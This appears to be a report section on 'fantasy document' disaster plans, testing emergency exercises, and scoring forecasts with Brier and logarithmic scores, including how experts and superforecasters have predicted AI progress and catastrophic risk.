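The sociologist Lee Clarke, in *Mission Improbable*, argues that many plans for unprecedented disasters are "fantasy documents". Organisations present them as promises they can keep, although nobody has the experience to know whether the plans would work. One of his examples is the US Postal Service's plan for delivering mail after a nuclear war. Members of Congress asked who would be left to write or read the letters, according to a review of the book by Guillén (2001). Another example is the oil industry's promise to collect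 10 million gallons of spilled oil from the sea.

Managers often plan for a rare disaster by treating it as a larger version of a familiar one, which makes an unknown danger look like an acceptable risk. Electricity companies, for example, based their plans for nuclear accidents on plans that had worked after natural disasters.

The operator could easily make this mistake. It deals with 200 small incidents a month, and its plan might say that staff will take bookings by hand if the agent has to stop. Staff could realistically do that at one site for an afternoon, but at all 200 sites, at five minutes a task, it would take about 83,000 hours a month, the work of more than 500 full-time staff. If the operator doesn't have those people, it isn't prepared for a stoppage at every site, even though the plan reassures customers.

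Guillén notes that Clarke is inconsistent about the effects of fantasy documents. Clarke sometimes suggests that they leave daily work unchanged, and sometimes that they make organisations less vigilant and less likely to learn. Guillén suspects that they do harm. In a study of the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, Clarke and Perrow also connect unrealistic plans with a failure to learn.

The review after an exercise can become a fantasy document too. *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents* (Birkland, 2009) argues that reports on the lessons of a disaster often serve mainly to prove that somebody in authority has acted. The essay *The myth of preparedness* extends the criticism to preparedness in general, which it compares to a ritual that suppresses the unexpected. Repeating an exercise helps keep the review from being an empty gesture, because it shows whether anyone fixed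 the faults. Having an outsider write a secret scenario helps bring the unexpected back into the exercise, but only what that person can imagine.

The best reply to Clarke is that an exercise can expose a fantasy document. The plan to take bookings by hand looks fine until a facilitator asks a site manager who will do it. RAND's participants said afterwards that the United States lacked the plans and capabilities it would need.

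Exercises also build working relationships. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, values scenario planning partly because it brings experts and decision-makers together to think about the unexpected. McConnell and Drennan (2006), in *Mission Impossible?*, accept that nobody can plan for everything, but say planning can develop a general ability to cope. Clarke describes several disasters in which realistic plans reduced the harm, and he wants organisations to admit what they can't control.

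There is better evidence that exercises find gaps than that they improve the response to a real emergency. Successful cases don't show what would have happened without the planning, and RAND's four runs had no comparison group. The operator could run a fairer test by holding the exercise at 100 of its 200 sites, chosen at random, and then a surprise drill at all 200. If staff take about 30 minutes on average to cut off the agent, with a standard deviation of 15 minutes, a difference of more than about four minutes between the two groups' averages would be unlikely to be due to chance. The test would still only measure performance in a drill, and in a real emergency staff may be frightened and the phones may fail.

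### How to score a forecast

Harford recounts that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed deeply about the Cold War. So he collected forecasts that he could check and waited for the results. The operator can do the same before it installs a new version. For each forecast, it should record the exact question, the probability, the deadline and the source that will settle the answer.

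The wording of a forecast question matters, as a dispute about the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) shows. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys this panel of AI experts and other forecasters every month. According to the post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a report presented one result as the probability of rapid AI progress. The survey had asked what percentage of the panel in 2030 would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. Somebody who was sure that 30 percent would choose it should have answered 30, however likely they thought rapid progress was.

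Once the results are in, the operator can score each forecast with the Brier score or the logarithmic score. The Brier score is (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability of an event and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is −ln q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both scores.

Suppose a confident engineer and a cautious site manager each make five forecasts about the new version.

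| Event in the first month | Engineer | Manager | Did it happen? | Engineer's Brier score | Manager's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 250 incidents | 5% | 30% | No | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| A day with 16 or more incidents | 5% | 30% | Yes | 0.9025 | 0.49 |
| A new kind of incident | 95% | 70% | Yes | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| A correction from the supplier | 95% | 70% | Yes | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
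| A site asks for the old version back | 5% | 30% | No | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Average | | | | 0.183 | 0.170 |

Both were on the right side of 50 percent four times out of five, but the manager has a slightly better Brier score because the engineer was so confident the one time he was wrong. The manager also has the better average logarithmic score, 0.53 against 0.64. Without the bad day, the engineer would have had a much better Brier score, 0.0025 against 0.09. In the long run, the engineer's confidence earns him a better score than the manager only if he is right more than about 83 percent of the time under the Brier score, or 85 percent under the logarithmic score.

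Under both scores, forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has an 80 percent chance, saying 80 percent gives an expected Brier score of 0.16, and saying 100 percent gives a worse one, 0.20. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and x instead of its square, the forecaster would do best by exaggerating to 100 percent.

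The logarithmic score is more useful than the Brier score for rare, severe incidents. Suppose one person gives such an incident a 1 percent chance and another gives it 0.01 percent, and it happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.98 and 1.00, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. A forecaster who said zero would have an infinite logarithmic score.

Five events are far too few to show who is the better forecaster. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Google's Gemini model on 1,417 questions. The newer version scored 0.129 and the older one 0.138, a difference of 0.009 with a 95 percent interval of 0.002 to 0.016. With 50 similar questions, the margin of error would be about 0.04, too large to detect that difference.

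Scores on different questions aren't comparable, because some questions are harder than others. Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* reports its author's score of 0.17 in one contest, which came 31st out of 842. A worse score of 0.20 came 17th out of 1,002 in another contest. The operator should therefore have its forecasters answer the same questions, and also score a simple rule such as "the same as last month" on those questions.

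### How forecasters have done on AI

In 2022, FRI collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers, which the Forecasting Research Institute reviews in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

AI improved faster than the participants expected. On four questions about AI benchmarks and competitions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave them 24.6 percent. For example, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did reach that level, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.95, while a forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25.

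The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. A general tendency to expect too little change therefore doesn't explain their errors on AI.

Over all 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate but still didn't beat the trend rule. OpenAI's deployment simulation had similar trouble beating the previous model's rates.

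Early results for LEAP's 2026 forecasts show the same underestimation. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14 percent of the hard problems in the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the Forecasting Research Institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

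That conclusion rests partly on a test that, as a reader pointed out, had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them. Earlier models had solved three between them, although none had solved more than one. A score of 33 percent on 15 problems has a 95 percent interval of roughly 15 to 58 percent. The experts' forecast was too low, but a single score can't show how much they misjudged AI's programming ability.

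LEAP also asked about the longest software tasks that AI can complete 80 percent of the time, with length measured by how long a human expert needs. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. The public's forecast was already too low, and most of the growth experts expected by December had happened by early May.

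Forecasts of AI progress aren't always too low. For 2025, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and an actual score of 40.7 percent. The largest error was on Cybench, a hacking test, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters also underestimated growth in AI revenue in 2025 but overestimated public attention to AI.

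Bold public predictions have often been wrong in the opposite direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five prominent predictions with known results. Four of them expected events too soon, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The website is small and picks the most attention-grabbing claims, so its list isn't a fair sample. But it is a reminder that test scores can rise years before the effects people expect to follow. The operator should allow for a new version that is more capable than forecast, especially at hacking, but shouldn't assume that customers will change as quickly.

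An operator should also ask more than one expert, because a single expert's forecast doesn't show how much experts disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in its forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

### Forecasts that are hard to score

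AI systems can now answer many ordinary forecasting questions roughly as well as the best human forecasters. Harford reports that superforecasters scored 68.9 on FRI's ForecastBench and the best specialised AI scored 68.8, where higher is better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest in which ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap had been about 20 points a year earlier.

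A planner's questions are often conditional, though. The operator wants to know how many wrong payments there will be with a spending limit of $1,000, compared with the current $500. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, FRI found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and FRI is working on a new test. Nobody can score the forecast for the limit the operator rejects unless the operator tries both limits, each at randomly chosen sites.

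A good average record can hide errors in the areas where they matter most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million settled questions from four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but the forecasts were systematically biased in some of the areas with the most serious consequences.

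Forecasts of catastrophe are the hardest to check. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) in 2026, reports that experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. If none has happened by 2030, a forecast of 0.3 percent will have a Brier score of almost zero, and a forecast of 5 percent will score 0.0025. That difference is smaller than any Liptay and colleagues could detect with 1,417 questions, and here there is only one question. The operator also can't use accuracy on short-term questions to decide whose estimate to believe, because in FRI's 2022 tournament it had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks.
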